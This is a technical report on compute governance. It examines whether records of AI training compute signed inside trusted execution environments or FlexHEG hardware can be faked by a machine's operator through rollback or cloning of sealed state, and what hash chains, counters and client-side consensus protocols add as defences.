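# Can attested records of AI training compute resist rollback and forking by the machine's operator, and what does a consensus layer add?

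## What trusted hardware and attestation promise

Compute governance regulates artificial intelligence through the chips that train and run it. Developers train the largest models on many thousands of specialised processors, and lawmakers use the amount of arithmetic in training as a rough proxy for how capable and risky a model may be. The European Union's AI Act, for example, puts extra duties on the makers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Someone has to count these operations to apply the rule, and for now developers count their own. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, compared the European, American and British approaches and found that all of them rely on self-reported figures, with no independent technical means of checking them.

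Some researchers propose that the chips record their own usage instead. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme in which a meter on the chip tracks clock cycles or another sign of activity, and the device signs the readings with a private key. An outsider with the matching public key can confirm that the readings came from that device. The signed readings form a compute record, meaning a logged claim about chip usage or a training run.

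The machine usually sits in a building that belongs to the company under scrutiny, or to a cloud firm working for it. The host operator is whoever controls that machine, including its operating system, disks and network connection. An outside verifier has to decide whether to believe a record produced entirely on the host operator's premises.

### What the processor guards and what the operator keeps

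A trusted execution environment, or TEE, might make such a record believable. It is an area of a processor that the machine's operating system cannot, by design, read or alter. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, attribute three properties to it. Confidentiality means the hardware encrypts a program's memory with keys the host's operating system never holds. Integrity means the hardware detects tampering with that memory, including attempts to restore old contents. Attestation means the hardware signs a statement of which software it loaded at launch, so that someone can check it remotely. The integrity property covers working memory but not files on a disk.

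Some TEEs, such as Intel's SGX, protect a single program, called an enclave. Others, such as Intel's newer TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, protect an entire virtual machine, which is a software-defined computer with its own operating system. A virtual machine protected this way is called a confidential virtual machine. This report uses "enclave" for both unless the difference matters.

The operator still has considerable control over an enclave. In *The Forking Way*, Wilde, Gruel and colleagues (2024) describe the usual assumptions that the hardware is trustworthy and that the operating system may be malicious and controls memory allocation, storage and the network. The operating system can drop or change any message entering or leaving an enclave, control when the enclave starts and how many copies start, and stop it at any time. Manufacturers do not claim to prevent an enclave from being stopped.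 In *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) say that Nvidia's protections do not cover a host that cuts the network or the power.

These assumptions suit the commercial setting in which TEEs developed, where a customer rents a computer and does not want its operator to read the customer's data. An operator that keeps stopping a customer's programs loses the customer. In compute governance, the operator may itself have something to hide, so commercial self-interest does not restrain it in the same way.

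Large training runs happen on graphics processors (GPUs). Nvidia has offered a confidential mode since its Hopper generation of GPUs, but *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), which examines this mode on the H100 chip, notes that it needs a confidential virtual machine on the central processor (CPU) beside it. Intel (2026) also writes in its attestation service's documentation that a GPU alone is not a complete TEE. The driver inside the virtual machine and the firmware on the GPU agree on secret keys. The virtual machine then encrypts its data and places them in memory that the host can see, and the GPU fetches them and decrypts them into memory that the host cannot see. A log of what the GPU did will therefore normally pass through the virtual machine, and any weakness in how the virtual machine stores things becomes a weakness of the log.

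Vendors already supported confidential computing across several GPUs by April 2026, when Ansari still called the lack of such support the central limitation. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe a mode on Nvidia's Blackwell chips in which up to eight GPUs serve one confidential virtual machine over encrypted links. Asad and Grunseid, who work for the vendor Confidential.ai, measured an overhead of 10 to 13 percent when training on eight such GPUs, but they measured only speed and assumed the security. A frontier run is far larger. O'Gara and colleagues give an example of more than 100,000 chips, so a record of a whole run would have to combine statements from thousands of separate machines.

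Confidentiality also conflicts with metering. GPUs contain performance counters that tally their operations, and O'Gara and colleagues see these as a model for secure meters. But the same counters could reveal what a tenant's program is doing, so Nvidia switches them off in full confidential mode, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur.

### Attestation, step by step

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an Internet Engineering Task Force document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines the standard vocabulary. An attester produces evidence about itself, a verifier appraises the evidence, and a relying party acts on the result. In compute governance, the attester would be the operator's machine, and a regulator might be both the verifier and the relying party.

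Attestation starts with a measurement. As the enclave loads, the hardware runs its code through a hash function, which turns an input of any length into a short fingerprint of fixed length. Nobody has a practical way to find two inputs with the same fingerprint, so a changed program gives a changed hash. *SoK* (Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues, 2025), a survey of confidential virtual machines in public clouds, shows that the amount of software measured varies. On TDX, one register holds the hash of the machine's initial configuration and firmware, and four more can cover the operating system and later events. On SEV-SNP, the launch measurement typically covers only the virtual firmware. Including the operating system's kernel requires extra patches, and without them even a correct measurement leaves out most of the software.

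The hardware then signs the measurement. On TDX, an Intel enclave checks the report and signs it. On AMD chips, a small separate processor signs the report with a key derived either from secrets unique to that chip or from a seed that AMD maintains for a particular cloud company.

A signature helps only if the verifier can tie the signing key to real hardware, which a chain of certificates makes possible. Gu and colleagues traced five certificates in this chain for the H100. Nvidia burns a device identity key into the GPU at the factory. On start-up, the GPU derives an attestation key from its built-in secret and measurements of its firmware, and the identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key. The identity key's own certificate leads up through a provisioner certificate and a model certificate to Nvidia's root certificate.

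Finally, the verifier replaces the root certificate it receives with its own stored copy, since a compromised driver could supply a false one. It verifies the certificate chain and checks with an Nvidia service whether the company has revoked any certificate in it. It then verifies the report's signature and compares the hashes in the report's 64 records with the values Nvidia has published for approved firmware and drivers, and attestation fails if any hash doesn't match. Because the GPU depends on the CPU, Intel recommends attesting both together. Intel's service checks the CPU's evidence, passes the GPU's to Nvidia, and returns one result covering up to eight GPUs.

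If every check passes, the verifier has good reason to think that a particular program started on a particular kind of genuine hardware, provided nobody has extracted the signing key. Somebody still has to read the code to find out whether the program counts FLOP correctly. Eisoldt and colleagues found that all the major cloud providers keep control of critical parts of the trusted software, and that some insert themselves into the attestation process. A regulator checking a run in one of those clouds would then depend, for part of its evidence, on the party that the hardware was supposed to exclude. O'Gara and colleagues add the more basic caution that the physical security of today's TEEs does not address untrusted hardware operators.

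### A new signature over old state

An operator could try to pass off last month's attestation as today's. To prevent this, the verifier sends the hardware an unpredictable random number, called a nonce. The hardware includes the nonce in what it signs; TDX and SEV-SNP reports both reserve 64 bytes for such data. If the signed data contains the right nonce and the signature is valid, the verifier can infer that the hardware signed after the verifier generated the nonce.

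Birkholz and colleagues point out that the nonce does not show how much time passed between the creation of a claim and its collection, and that a device may have generated the values long before it signed them. They write that the signer is responsible for keeping those values up to date. A clock would help, but many TEEs have no trustworthy clock inside. An enclave can therefore meet that responsibility only if it has a reliable record of its own past, and most of that record is stored on the operator's disk.

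An enclave loses its working memory when it stops, so it must first store anything it will need later, such as a running total of operations. The standard method is sealing, in which the enclave encrypts and authenticates the data with a key and leaves the result on the operator's disk. According to Wilde and colleagues, the processor derives that key from its own master key and the enclave's identity, which is the hash of the enclave's code and platform. A different program, or the same program on another machine, gets a different key and cannot open the file. Intel's introduction to SGX sealing describes a looser setting, the default in the company's development kit, under which different versions of an enclave, and different programs by the same developer, can share a key. Under either setting, the operator can neither read the sealed state nor change it without detection.

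Sealing does not guarantee freshness, the property that the state an enclave loads is the latest it saved. Suppose an enclave seals its state every evening. Monday's file and Friday's file are both validly protected under the same key. If the operator keeps Monday's file and supplies it after a restart on Saturday, the enclave cannot detect that the file is out of date, as Wilde and colleagues explain. This is a rollback attack. The operator can also run two instances of one enclave on the same machine. Because the instances share a sealing key and attestation cannot distinguish them, a cloning attack is possible.

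When a developer asked on Intel's forum whether SGX guarantees the freshness of sealed data, an Intel employee answered that the CPU "does not directly provide such protection" and pointed to counters and a trusted time source elsewhere in the system.

Confidential virtual machines have the same problem. Many use a virtual version of the trusted platform module (TPM), a security chip that stores keys and measurements. A physical TPM keeps its persistent memory inside the chip, but a virtual one typically keeps it in a file on the host. Eisoldt and colleagues warn that encrypting this file does not by itself prevent tampering or rollback. In Nvidia's white paper, Nertney and Mandakolathur list "data rollback and replay attacks" among the threats that confidential mode covers. The mechanism they describe is a message counter at each end of the link between CPU and GPU, which makes a recorded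 message fail if someone sends it again. It does not stop the host from restoring an old file.

The nonce and the sealed file do not prevent rollback, because an enclave that has restarted from old state will still answer a new challenge with a genuine signature.

### What hash chains and Merkle trees can detect

One natural response is to make the log itself tamper-evident, so that anyone can detect an alteration afterwards. Suppose an enclave logs four entries, e₁ to e₄, one for each week that a machine has run. Writing H for a hash function, a hash chain folds each entry into the hash of everything before it:

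h₁ = H(e₁), h₂ = H(h₁, e₂), h₃ = H(h₂, e₃), h₄ = H(h₃, e₄)

The enclave signs the last value, h₄, called the head. If the operator later edits e₂, the values h₂, h₃ and h₄ all change, so the recomputed head no longer matches the signed one. The operator cannot sign a replacement because the key is inside the TEE. The measurement registers of a TPM work on the same principle. Software cannot write a value into them directly and can only extend what is already there.

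A Merkle tree, after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, combines the hashes in pairs. Let a₁ to a₄ be the hashes of the four entries. Then:

p = H(a₁, a₂), q = H(a₃, a₄), r = H(p, q)

The enclave signs the root, r. Editing any entry changes the root, just as it changes the head of a chain. The advantage over a chain is that a verifier can check one entry without the rest. To show that e₃ belongs to the log, the operator supplies e₃, a₄ and p. The verifier hashes e₃ to get a₃, combines it with a₄ to get q, combines p with q, and compares the result with r. This takes two extra hashes for a log of four entries and about twenty for a log of a million.

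Neither structure lets a verifier detect that the operator has presented an older copy of the whole log. The enclave signed h₃ at the end of the third week. If the operator now presents e₁, e₂ and e₃ with that signed h₃, every link recomputes correctly and the signature is genuine. The same is true of the tree, because the enclave would also have signed the three-entry root, H(p, a₃). Nothing in the copy shows that there was a fourth week. To detect the rollback, the verifier needs the latest head, or at least the entry count, four, from a source the operator cannot reset.

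Hashing reduces the problem from protecting a log of any length to protecting a single short value. Much of the research on rollback is about where to keep that value: in a counter on the same machine, with a group of other machines, on a blockchain, or with independent witnesses. Even then, a signature and an intact chain establish only part of what a verifier needs to know. Anyone holding a compute record needs to ask four questions about it.

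- Is the record current? A valid log may end before the events that matter.
- Is it the only version? From h₃ an enclave and its clone can each add a different fourth entry, and both histories will pass every check above.
- Did genuine hardware make it? Attestation addresses this directly, for as long as the signing keys stay secret.
- Is anything missing? A chip that never reported to any enclave leaves no entry to check.

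## The compute records that governance proposals rely on

Under the AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have high-impact capabilities and so to pose a systemic risk. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) notes that the developer may rebut this presumption. Unless it does so, the developer must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties only since August 2, 2026. It can now evaluate a model before release, restrict its access to the market and fine the developer up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that the Commission can revise the 10²⁵ threshold by itself and that France and Germany had pushed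 it to do so. In April 2026, observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months, but the Commission had not committed to an update (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). In September, Ansari (2026) still listed 10²⁵ as in force in *Beyond Training*. The American duty to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations ended in January 2025, when a new executive order revoked the old one.

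Regulators still depend on what developers report about themselves. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives two examples of how ordinary accounting could mislead them. A developer with its own data centre could claim that 80 percent of its computing serves users and 20 percent trains models, when all of it is used for one training run. It could also describe the stages of one long run as several unrelated runs. Ansari cites a model by the research organisation RAND in which BLOOM, a language model trained with 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP, appears as 58 separate training runs of 10²² FLOP each.

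The threshold applies to cumulative training compute, so a useful record has to add up work across stages, machines and months. It also has to survive frequent interruptions. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100 chips, and Petrie and Aarne note that the run stopped 466 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Hardware faults caused most of the unexpected stops. Not every stop restarts every machine, but restarts are common enough that a verifier can't treat one as a sign of cheating. For each proposed kind of record, it therefore matters what has to survive a restart and who stores it in the meantime.

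### Training transcripts

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) introduced the training transcript, a record with enough information about a training run to prove how it produced the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Under the proposed scheme, the developer would save this transcript, and firmware on the chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights. Governments would also monitor the chip supply chain so that nobody could build up a large stock of untracked chips. Consumer devices would be exempt.

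Petrie and Aarne summarise how an audit would work. The chip takes snapshots of the weights at random moments and stores a hash of each one securely in hardware. Later, the developer hands over full snapshots that match the hashes, along with the code and training data that explain how the weights changed between snapshots. An auditor can then check the explanation by recomputing parts of the run.

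Hashing lets the developer keep the snapshots on its own disks, because a changed snapshot would no longer match its hash. A model with 405 billion weights, the size of the largest Llama 3, fills about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Each chip holds only a share of that, but the snapshots are still bulky. A typical hash takes only 32 bytes.

The scheme's security depends on where the hashes are stored. If they stay in the chip, as in Petrie and Aarne's summary, they have to survive every restart until an inspector reads them. In Ansari's summary, the firmware may instead send them to a server that the verifier trusts. Changes to the chip's memory can't remove a hash once it has reached that server, but the hash has to get there over a network connection that the host operator controls.

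The methods for checking also need work. Zero-knowledge proofs would let a developer prove a claim without revealing the data behind it, but Ansari reports that Shavit found them too inefficient at this scale. Shavit proposed that the developer and verifier run the checks on a neutral cluster they both trust, and left provably secure and efficient protocols to future research. Petrie and Aarne write that manual audits could expose sensitive information and take skilled engineers a long time, especially if developers use very different model designs.

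### FlexHEG and its FLOP count

Petrie and Aarne's own proposal, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), is meant to produce evidence without handing over that much. It adds two components to an AI chip. The guarantee processor monitors the chip's activity, checks it against a set of rules, and can sign a certificate that the chip complied. The secure enclosure protects the equipment from physical tampering. For verifying past use, the enclosure only has to be tamper-evident, so an inspector can see if someone has opened it. If the device also has to enforce rules on future use, the enclosure must permanently disable the chip before an intruder can bypass those rules.

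In the version Petrie and Aarne develop furthest, all data and instructions entering the chip pass through a component called the interlock. The guarantee processor can read this traffic, so a verifier does not have to trust the chip's internal workings. They suggest building the interlock into the network card, which a third party might be able to modify without redesigning the AI chip.

The interlock makes it possible to count FLOP across many chips. Petrie and Aarne assume that each interlock can keep a count for its own chip, using performance counters, the code that the chip runs, or its power consumption. The method then has four steps:

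1. Each chip powers off for long enough to clear its memory, and then starts again.
2. The interlock generates a new session ID and sets the FLOP counter for that session to zero.
3. Whenever the chip sends data to another chip, the interlock places its entire FLOP log in front of the data.
4. The receiving interlock reads this log and adds any sources that are new to it. For sources it already has, it keeps the higher of the two counts.

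The log has a separate entry for each source because a single running total would count some work twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 FLOP and sends the result to chip B, which performs another 1,000 and sends its result back. If the chips passed on only totals, B would report 3,000, and A would add this to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. With separate entries, A receives a log that lists 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B. It already has the 2,000, so it adds only B's 1,000, for a correct total of 3,000.

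Write Lᵢ(s) for the count that interlock i holds for source s. When data arrives from interlock j, interlock i updates every entry:

Lᵢ(s) ← max(Lᵢ(s), Lⱼ(s))

The total behind the data is the sum of Lᵢ(s) over all sources. Taking the maximum works because the count for a session only goes up. A restarted chip counts from zero again, so it needs a new session ID, and the other chips keep the old session's count as a separate entry. The sum covers all the computing that could have influenced the data, with one possible exception. Petrie and Aarne point out that it may miss work towards messages that a chip never sent, such as failed attempts to generate synthetic training text.

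The log is small enough to send with the data. Each chip's entry uses 16 bytes for the session ID and 12 bytes for the count, which can go up to about 8 × 10²⁸. A million entries therefore take 28 million bytes, which Petrie and Aarne round to 30 megabytes. They consider this insignificant compared with the gigabytes that chips in a large cluster typically exchange.

### Data that returns after a restart

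A training run regularly saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights from which it can resume. The count starts by clearing the chip's memory, so the chip has to reload any checkpoint from an earlier session from outside. Exported data can carry a signed certificate containing its detailed FLOP log, so that later users can add up the work correctly. Data without a certificate is harder to account for, because it might be ordinary training text or it might contain the results of an earlier run. In the second case, the earlier run's FLOP would drop out of the count, which Petrie and Aarne call FLOP "laundering".

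They propose hashing the incoming data and logging the hash and the amount of data. An auditor who has inspected the same data and found, for example, that people wrote it can then vouch for the hash. Alternatively, the rules can require that the data has existed for a certain time. An auditor could confirm having seen the hash that long ago, or the hash could appear in the history of a public blockchain, a ledger that many separately owned computers maintain together. The blockchain would show that the data is at least as old as the entry, but not what the data contains or how much computing went into it.

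Petrie and Aarne work through an example in which the system halts any workload at 10²⁶ FLOP and outside data has to wait three months. A developer who wants to reach 10²⁷ FLOP then needs ten stages, each continuing from the previous stage's checkpoint. Petrie and Aarne count ten restarts and so at least 30 months. But ten stages have only nine gaps, which makes 27 months plus computing time, unless the first stage's training data also has to wait. The delay slows such a developer considerably but does not stop it. Ansari puts the historical doubling time of frontier training compute at about six months, which would mean a 32-fold increase over 30 months.

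A developer might also try to split one run between clusters working side by side. These clusters have to exchange results constantly, so Petrie and Aarne think a delay of seconds could be enough to hinder them. The interlock could impose this delay by holding the data in a buffer. Petrie and Aarne would let in small amounts of unexplained data without a significant delay, provided the system logs the amounts so they cannot build up over time.

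### What the guarantee processor has to remember

In this design, the FLOP counter does not need to survive a restart, because each restart begins a new session and earlier work returns only as data that the interlock has logged. The logs do need to survive, and Petrie and Aarne want the guarantee processor to have enough non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents without power, to store months of them locally.

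A log's size depends on how much detail it records. The most detailed log they consider describes every operation a chip performs and would grow by an estimated 10 kilobytes per second on each chip, or about 26 gigabytes a month and nearly 80 gigabytes over three months. A cluster of 100,000 chips would produce a gigabyte every second, too much for each device to keep a full copy. The FLOP log avoids this problem because it keeps only one count per source.

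Petrie and Aarne do not expect all of this memory to be secure. Their list of features for the guarantee processor includes a smaller secure non-volatile memory for detecting changes to other memory that is "partially untrusted". As with a hash chain, the secure memory only has to hold the latest short value, but it has to keep that value through every power cut. They give this requirement one line, although months of stored logs can't be trusted unless it is met.

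Policy partly determines how long the logs stay on the operator's premises. Petrie and Aarne mention storing them locally, like an aircraft's black box, and exporting them only to investigate an incident. Regulators could also get access after a set delay, so that developers worry less about leaking their newest methods. Both arrangements protect trade secrets, but they also lengthen the time that the only copy of the record is in the operator's building.

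An outsider can learn much earlier which chips are about to work together, depending on how the design distributes public keys. Each guarantee processor needs the others' public keys before the chips can exchange encrypted data. It could request them from an external governance system, which would learn about the cluster by approving the connections. Petrie and Aarne describe an alternative in which the processor looks up the keys in a table on the device, and no outside body receives a record of the cluster.

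### Signed logs, single instances and usage limits

In April 2026, Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, proposed three rules as a simpler starting point for hardware with FlexHEG or ordinary TEEs. A logging rule would require every training run above a certain size to generate a signed record of the metered quantities and the chips involved. A single-instance rule would allow models at roughly the current frontier to run only as attested instances, to prevent unauthorised copies. A check-in rule would require the hardware to attest its compliance at regular intervals, and a missed check-in would restrict its capabilities without shutting it down.

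The logging rule does not specify who stores the signed record. An enclave on today's hardware would normally seal its part of the record and store it on the operator's disk. Check-ins could help, because they put an outside authority in regular contact with the hardware, but Gomes does not say whether they would include the current state of the log. For sites without a permanent network connection, Gomes suggests secure logging in non-volatile memory, licences that the hardware can verify offline, and inspections. The record would then remain on site between inspections.

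Other proposals limit computing directly. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), by Ramiah and colleagues, describes FLOP caps built into the hardware, which could automatically halt a training run before it exceeds its authorised limit. One option is to fit existing chips with secure modules that track their use. The module's running total would have to survive restarts, or the cap would apply only to computing done since the last restart. The paper rates the tamper resistance of FlexHEG as high but acknowledges that distributed training could partly circumvent it.

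A usage allowance counts down instead of up as the chip computes. A design by Petrie that Ansari reviews spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block holds an allowance and disables an essential piece of logic when the allowance reaches zero. The chip then needs a new signed licence from the regulator to continue. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would take up about half a percent of the 80 billion transistors on an H100.

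Losing this kind of state need not benefit the operator. A chip that lost its allowance in a power cut could start at zero and wait for another licence, which would be inconvenient but would not hide any computing. The chip must still reject licences it has already used. According to Ansari, the attacks that Petrie catalogues include licence reuse. In Petrie's design, the chip generates its own nonces, which can tie a licence to a single request.

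### How ready the designs are

Ansari's April paper rates 20 hardware mechanisms on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" means that functional prototypes or production systems exist. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering but no fundamental research, while those that "require R&D" are plausible but lack working prototypes. The lowest rating is "speculative". Where sources disagreed, Ansari chose the more cautious rating.

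| Record | What has to survive a restart | Who stores it | Rating by Ansari, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud usage and billing data | Chip-hours and hardware allocated to each customer | The cloud provider | Currently deployable |
| Training transcript | Hashes of the snapshots, and the snapshots themselves | The chip or a trusted server for the hashes; the developer for the snapshots | Requires R&D |
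| FlexHEG FLOP log | The log and a short value to check it against | The guarantee processor and its attached memory | Requires R&D |
| Usage allowance | The remaining allowance, unless the chip restarts at zero | The chip | Requires R&D |
| Workload log signed in a TEE | The log and any running totals | Normally the host operator, as sealed state | Requires R&D |

Of these records, only cloud providers' own data already exists on a large scale. Each provider operates the host machines and keeps this data in an ordinary database. The data may still be useful when the provider has no interest in protecting the developer, but it does not cover computers that developers own, and each provider has data only on its own customers.

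The other records may take years to become available. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, which would then take another four years to become widespread. Petrie and Aarne estimate 3.7 to 7.9 years for hardware built into new chips, based on one to four years of design work plus the 2.7 to 3.9 years that a new generation of chips takes to displace the old one in frontier development. They think retrofitting or a firmware update could be possible within two to four years if integration is straightforward. Ansari concludes that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least mature.

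The low rating for TEEs rests partly on an outdated account of Nvidia's multi-GPU support. Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025 that Nvidia's confidential mode was an early-access release that worked only within a single server. A year later, Ansari repeated a stricter claim from an earlier FlexHEG report, that the mode did not support multi-GPU workloads at all.

Even with Nvidia's newer mode, which supports eight GPUs per virtual machine, a run on 100,000 chips would use 12,500 virtual machines. Each would have its own attestation and stored state, and each could restart at a different time. O'Gara and colleagues list the use of TEEs across many GPUs and servers as an open research question, including what hardware and protocol changes it would require.

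Ansari is somewhat more optimistic about the technology in a later paper, which covers the running of finished models. The paper rates TEE attestation of a model's outputs as near-term because the hardware is already in production, though there is not yet a service that makes the attestation available to customers. Ansari found that Nvidia had publicly documented confidential computing for its H100 and B200 chips, but that none of the four AI providers in the study offered it through their interfaces. The paper also considers who might try to defeat each of its 20 mechanisms, and it found none adequate against a highly capable state that was itself running the model.

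### What these proposals say about rollback and cloning

Petrie and Aarne use "rollback" in a narrower sense, to mean reinstalling old firmware rather than restoring old sealed data. They want the guarantee processor to have secure boot with rollback protection, so that it refuses firmware with a version number lower than one in its secure memory. This prevents an operator from returning to firmware with known flaws, but it does not show whether a log written by the current firmware is the latest one. They come closest to addressing that problem with the secure memory for detecting changes to stored data. They also mention resetting a FLOP counter, but as an example of what someone might do with physical access and specialised laboratory tools.

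O'Gara and colleagues list monotonic counters, which can only go up, and secure memory among the hardware components for governance. Both are standard defences against rollback within a single machine.

Gomes addresses the subject most directly, through two systems from the TEE literature. TALOS, by Vasileiadis and colleagues (2025), moves enclaves between machines and ties each running instance to one system-level identifier, which is meant to prevent cloning. It has prototypes on Intel SGX and on Keystone, an open TEE design for RISC-V processors. Keyfort, a 2026 extension of Keystone, adds timekeeping inside the enclave and state continuity, which includes rollback protection. It adds about 750 lines to the code that must be trusted, and moving an enclave to another machine interrupts service for 0.7 seconds.

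Gomes says these systems provide "part of the technical foundation" for the single-instance rule, and the qualifier "part of" seems justified. The Keyfort figure applies to enclaves with up to 16 kilobytes of state, whereas the FlexHEG log for a million sources would be nearly two thousand times larger. The SGX and Keystone prototypes also don't show how the methods would work for a confidential virtual machine with eight GPUs attached.

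Gomes wants to prevent unauthorised copies of a finished model, so the single-instance requirement covers models in use. The separate rule on training logs requires a signed record, but it does not require that only one instance of the logging program exists or that the program resumes from its latest state after a restart. The same protections could in principle apply to the logging program, but Gomes does not propose this.

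## How rollback and cloning attacks work on sealed state

Every time an enclave restarts, it has to take its own past from the host operator's disk. Wilde and colleagues use a small model to show what can go wrong. The enclave begins in a state s₀, which might be an empty log or an opening balance. Each input i moves it to a new state, which depends only on that input and the state before it:

sⱼ = f(sⱼ₋₁, i)

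The enclave seals each new state to disk so that it can recover after a crash. If the operator is honest and two inputs arrive, i₁ and then i₂, the enclave moves through

s₁ = f(s₀, i₁), s₂ = f(s₁, i₂)

The final state, s₂, reflects both inputs in the order in which they arrived.

### Two histories from one starting state

In a rollback attack, the enclave stops after sealing s₁, and the operator supplies s₀ when it restarts. The next input then produces

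s₂′ = f(s₀, i₂)

The program could have reached this state legitimately if i₁ had never arrived. The enclave did process i₁, and someone may hold a receipt for it, but the new history contains no record of i₁.

In a cloning attack, the operator runs a second instance of the same program on the same machine and starts both instances from s₀. One receives i₁ and the other receives i₂:

s₁ = f(s₀, i₁), s₁′ = f(s₀, i₂)

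The clone ends up in the same state as the rolled-back enclave. But the original instance is still running, so the operator has two instances with separate histories and can send each request to either one.

*The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (Briongos, Karame and colleagues, 2026) points out that someone who can revert an account balance can spend the same coins more than once. Suppose s₀ records a balance of 100, and each input is a request to pay 80 to a different shop. In the honest history, the enclave makes the first payment, seals a balance of 20 and refuses the second request. If it instead handles the second request from s₀, it approves that payment too. The account has then paid out 160 from a balance of 100, and each sealed state shows a plausible balance of 20.

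Another common example is a limit on password attempts. *ROLLBACCINE* (Chu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) gives a short program that blocks an account after ten attempts and stores the count on disk so that the limit still applies after a reboot. An operator who can restore the disk to an earlier state gets unlimited guesses without having to read or forge the counter.

*No Forking Way* (Briongos, Soriente and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes copying a running SGX enclave, including its memory, from starting a new instance with the same code and saved state. SGX prevents the first by design. The sealing key restricts the second to the original machine, but only the available computing resources limit how many instances can run there.

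If the program can reliably reject old state, for example with a monotonic counter, forking also depends on timing. A clone that starts after the original has sealed s₂ must load s₂, so it continues the same history. Briongos and colleagues explain that to create a fork, both instances must be running at the same time between two state updates. A counter therefore prevents some forks but not all.

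Cloning can have the same result as a rollback. *A Last-Level Defense for Application Integrity and Confidentiality* (Fernandez, Brito and colleagues, 2023) describes a clone that confirms a transaction before the operator shuts the clone down. The transaction is then missing from the surviving history.

Researchers also define rollback differently. *ROTE*, a paper on a defence for SGX, counts starting several instances as rollback, whereas Wilde and colleagues use the word only for the return of old state. A system described as having "rollback protection" may therefore not be protected against cloning.

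### Why the usual checks still pass

A rolled-back file passes the enclave's integrity check because nobody has changed it. The enclave itself produced the old state s₀ and its authentication tag, so the check succeeds just as it would after an ordinary power cut.

Attestation does not help against clones either. According to Briongos and colleagues, Intel acknowledges that it has no way to distinguish two enclaves with the same code on the same platform. If a client attests one instance and gives it a secret, which the instance then seals to disk, every clone on the machine can unseal it. A clone can then present both a genuine attestation and the credentials that clients expect from the original.

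A client might not repeat the attestation after an enclave restarts. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (Brandenburger, Lorenz and colleagues, 2017) describes a system in which the enclave stores its communication key in its sealed state. Clients accept any enclave that holds this key, since only the attested program on that machine can unseal it. This lets the service recover from a crash without help from an administrator. But an enclave that has loaded an old copy of the state also holds the key, so clients accept it too.

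An enclave cannot detect a rollback after a restart by comparing the state the operator supplies with a hash of its latest state kept inside the TEE. Brandenburger and colleagues explain that the TEE's memory is volatile, so the restart that gives the operator a chance to substitute old state also erases the hash. The enclave also cannot treat every restart as an attack, because it cannot distinguish a deliberate stop from a crash.

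### What separate clients can and cannot detect

Clients outside the machine keep their memory when the enclave loses its own, so they may be able to detect attacks that the enclave cannot. Brandenburger and colleagues study clients that share one enclave on an untrusted server. They describe it as well known that such clients cannot detect rollback or forking unless they communicate directly with each other.

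The result comes from earlier research on untrusted file servers. *Building Secure File Systems out of Byzantine Storage* gives a simple case. User A logs in, changes a file and logs out. User B doesn't know whether A has logged in, so a malicious server can hide the change from B without detection.

*Efficient Fork-Linearizable Access to Untrusted Shared Memory* (Cachin, shelat and Shraer, 2007) shows that if clients have no common clock and can communicate only through the server, no protocol can prevent the server from hiding the latest operation from another client. Suppose client A carried out the latest operation. The server returns to its state from just before that operation and then answers client B. B receives exactly the messages it would have received if A had done nothing, so it cannot detect the rollback. A's signature on the missing operation doesn't help because B never receives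 it.

A TEE prevents the operator from inventing operations or changing the enclave's answers. The operator can still restart the enclave from a state that predates A's operation, or direct A and B to different clones. In either case, B again receives nothing that would reveal the omission.

Since clients can't rule out forks, researchers have looked for the strongest guarantee still possible. The usual standard for a shared service is linearizability, which means all operations appear to happen one at a time, in a single order that agrees with real time. If A's update finishes before B's request begins, B's answer must reflect the update.

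Fork-linearizability relaxes this by allowing the single order to split. Each client still gets a consistent history that includes all of its own operations, but different clients may get different histories. If two histories contain the same operation, both must be identical up to that operation. The histories therefore form a tree. They are the same until the server first shows two clients different things, and after that the branches can never rejoin.

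Suppose A and B have both seen operations 1 to 5, and the server then hides A's operation 6 from B. If the server later showed B operation 7, which A carried out after operation 6, B's history would contain 7 without 6 while A's contained both, which fork-linearizability does not allow. To keep operation 6 hidden, the server must also hide everything A does afterwards for as long as B uses the service.

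This makes a small deception much harder to keep up. Mazières and colleagues write that any inconsistency should cause "all hell to break loose", so that people notice it in ordinary conversation. They also suggest a dedicated machine that updates the file system once a day. A user cut off from that machine would stop receiving its updates. Users who see the effect of someone's recent operation can also confirm that they shared a history with that person up to that point.

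Brandenburger and colleagues built a protocol of this kind for enclaves. The enclave numbers each operation and adds it to a hash chain. Each client stores the number and hash of its last operation and sends both with its next request. The enclave stops if they do not match its own record for that client, so if the operator has rolled the enclave back past a client's last operation, that client's next request exposes the rollback.

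The check does not catch a rollback that removes only other clients' operations, so the enclave also reports the latest operation that a majority of clients are known to have seen. If the operator cuts some clients off from the majority on a separate branch, they still receive answers, but the reported operation stops advancing. Before relying on an important operation, a client can wait until a majority is known to have seen it.

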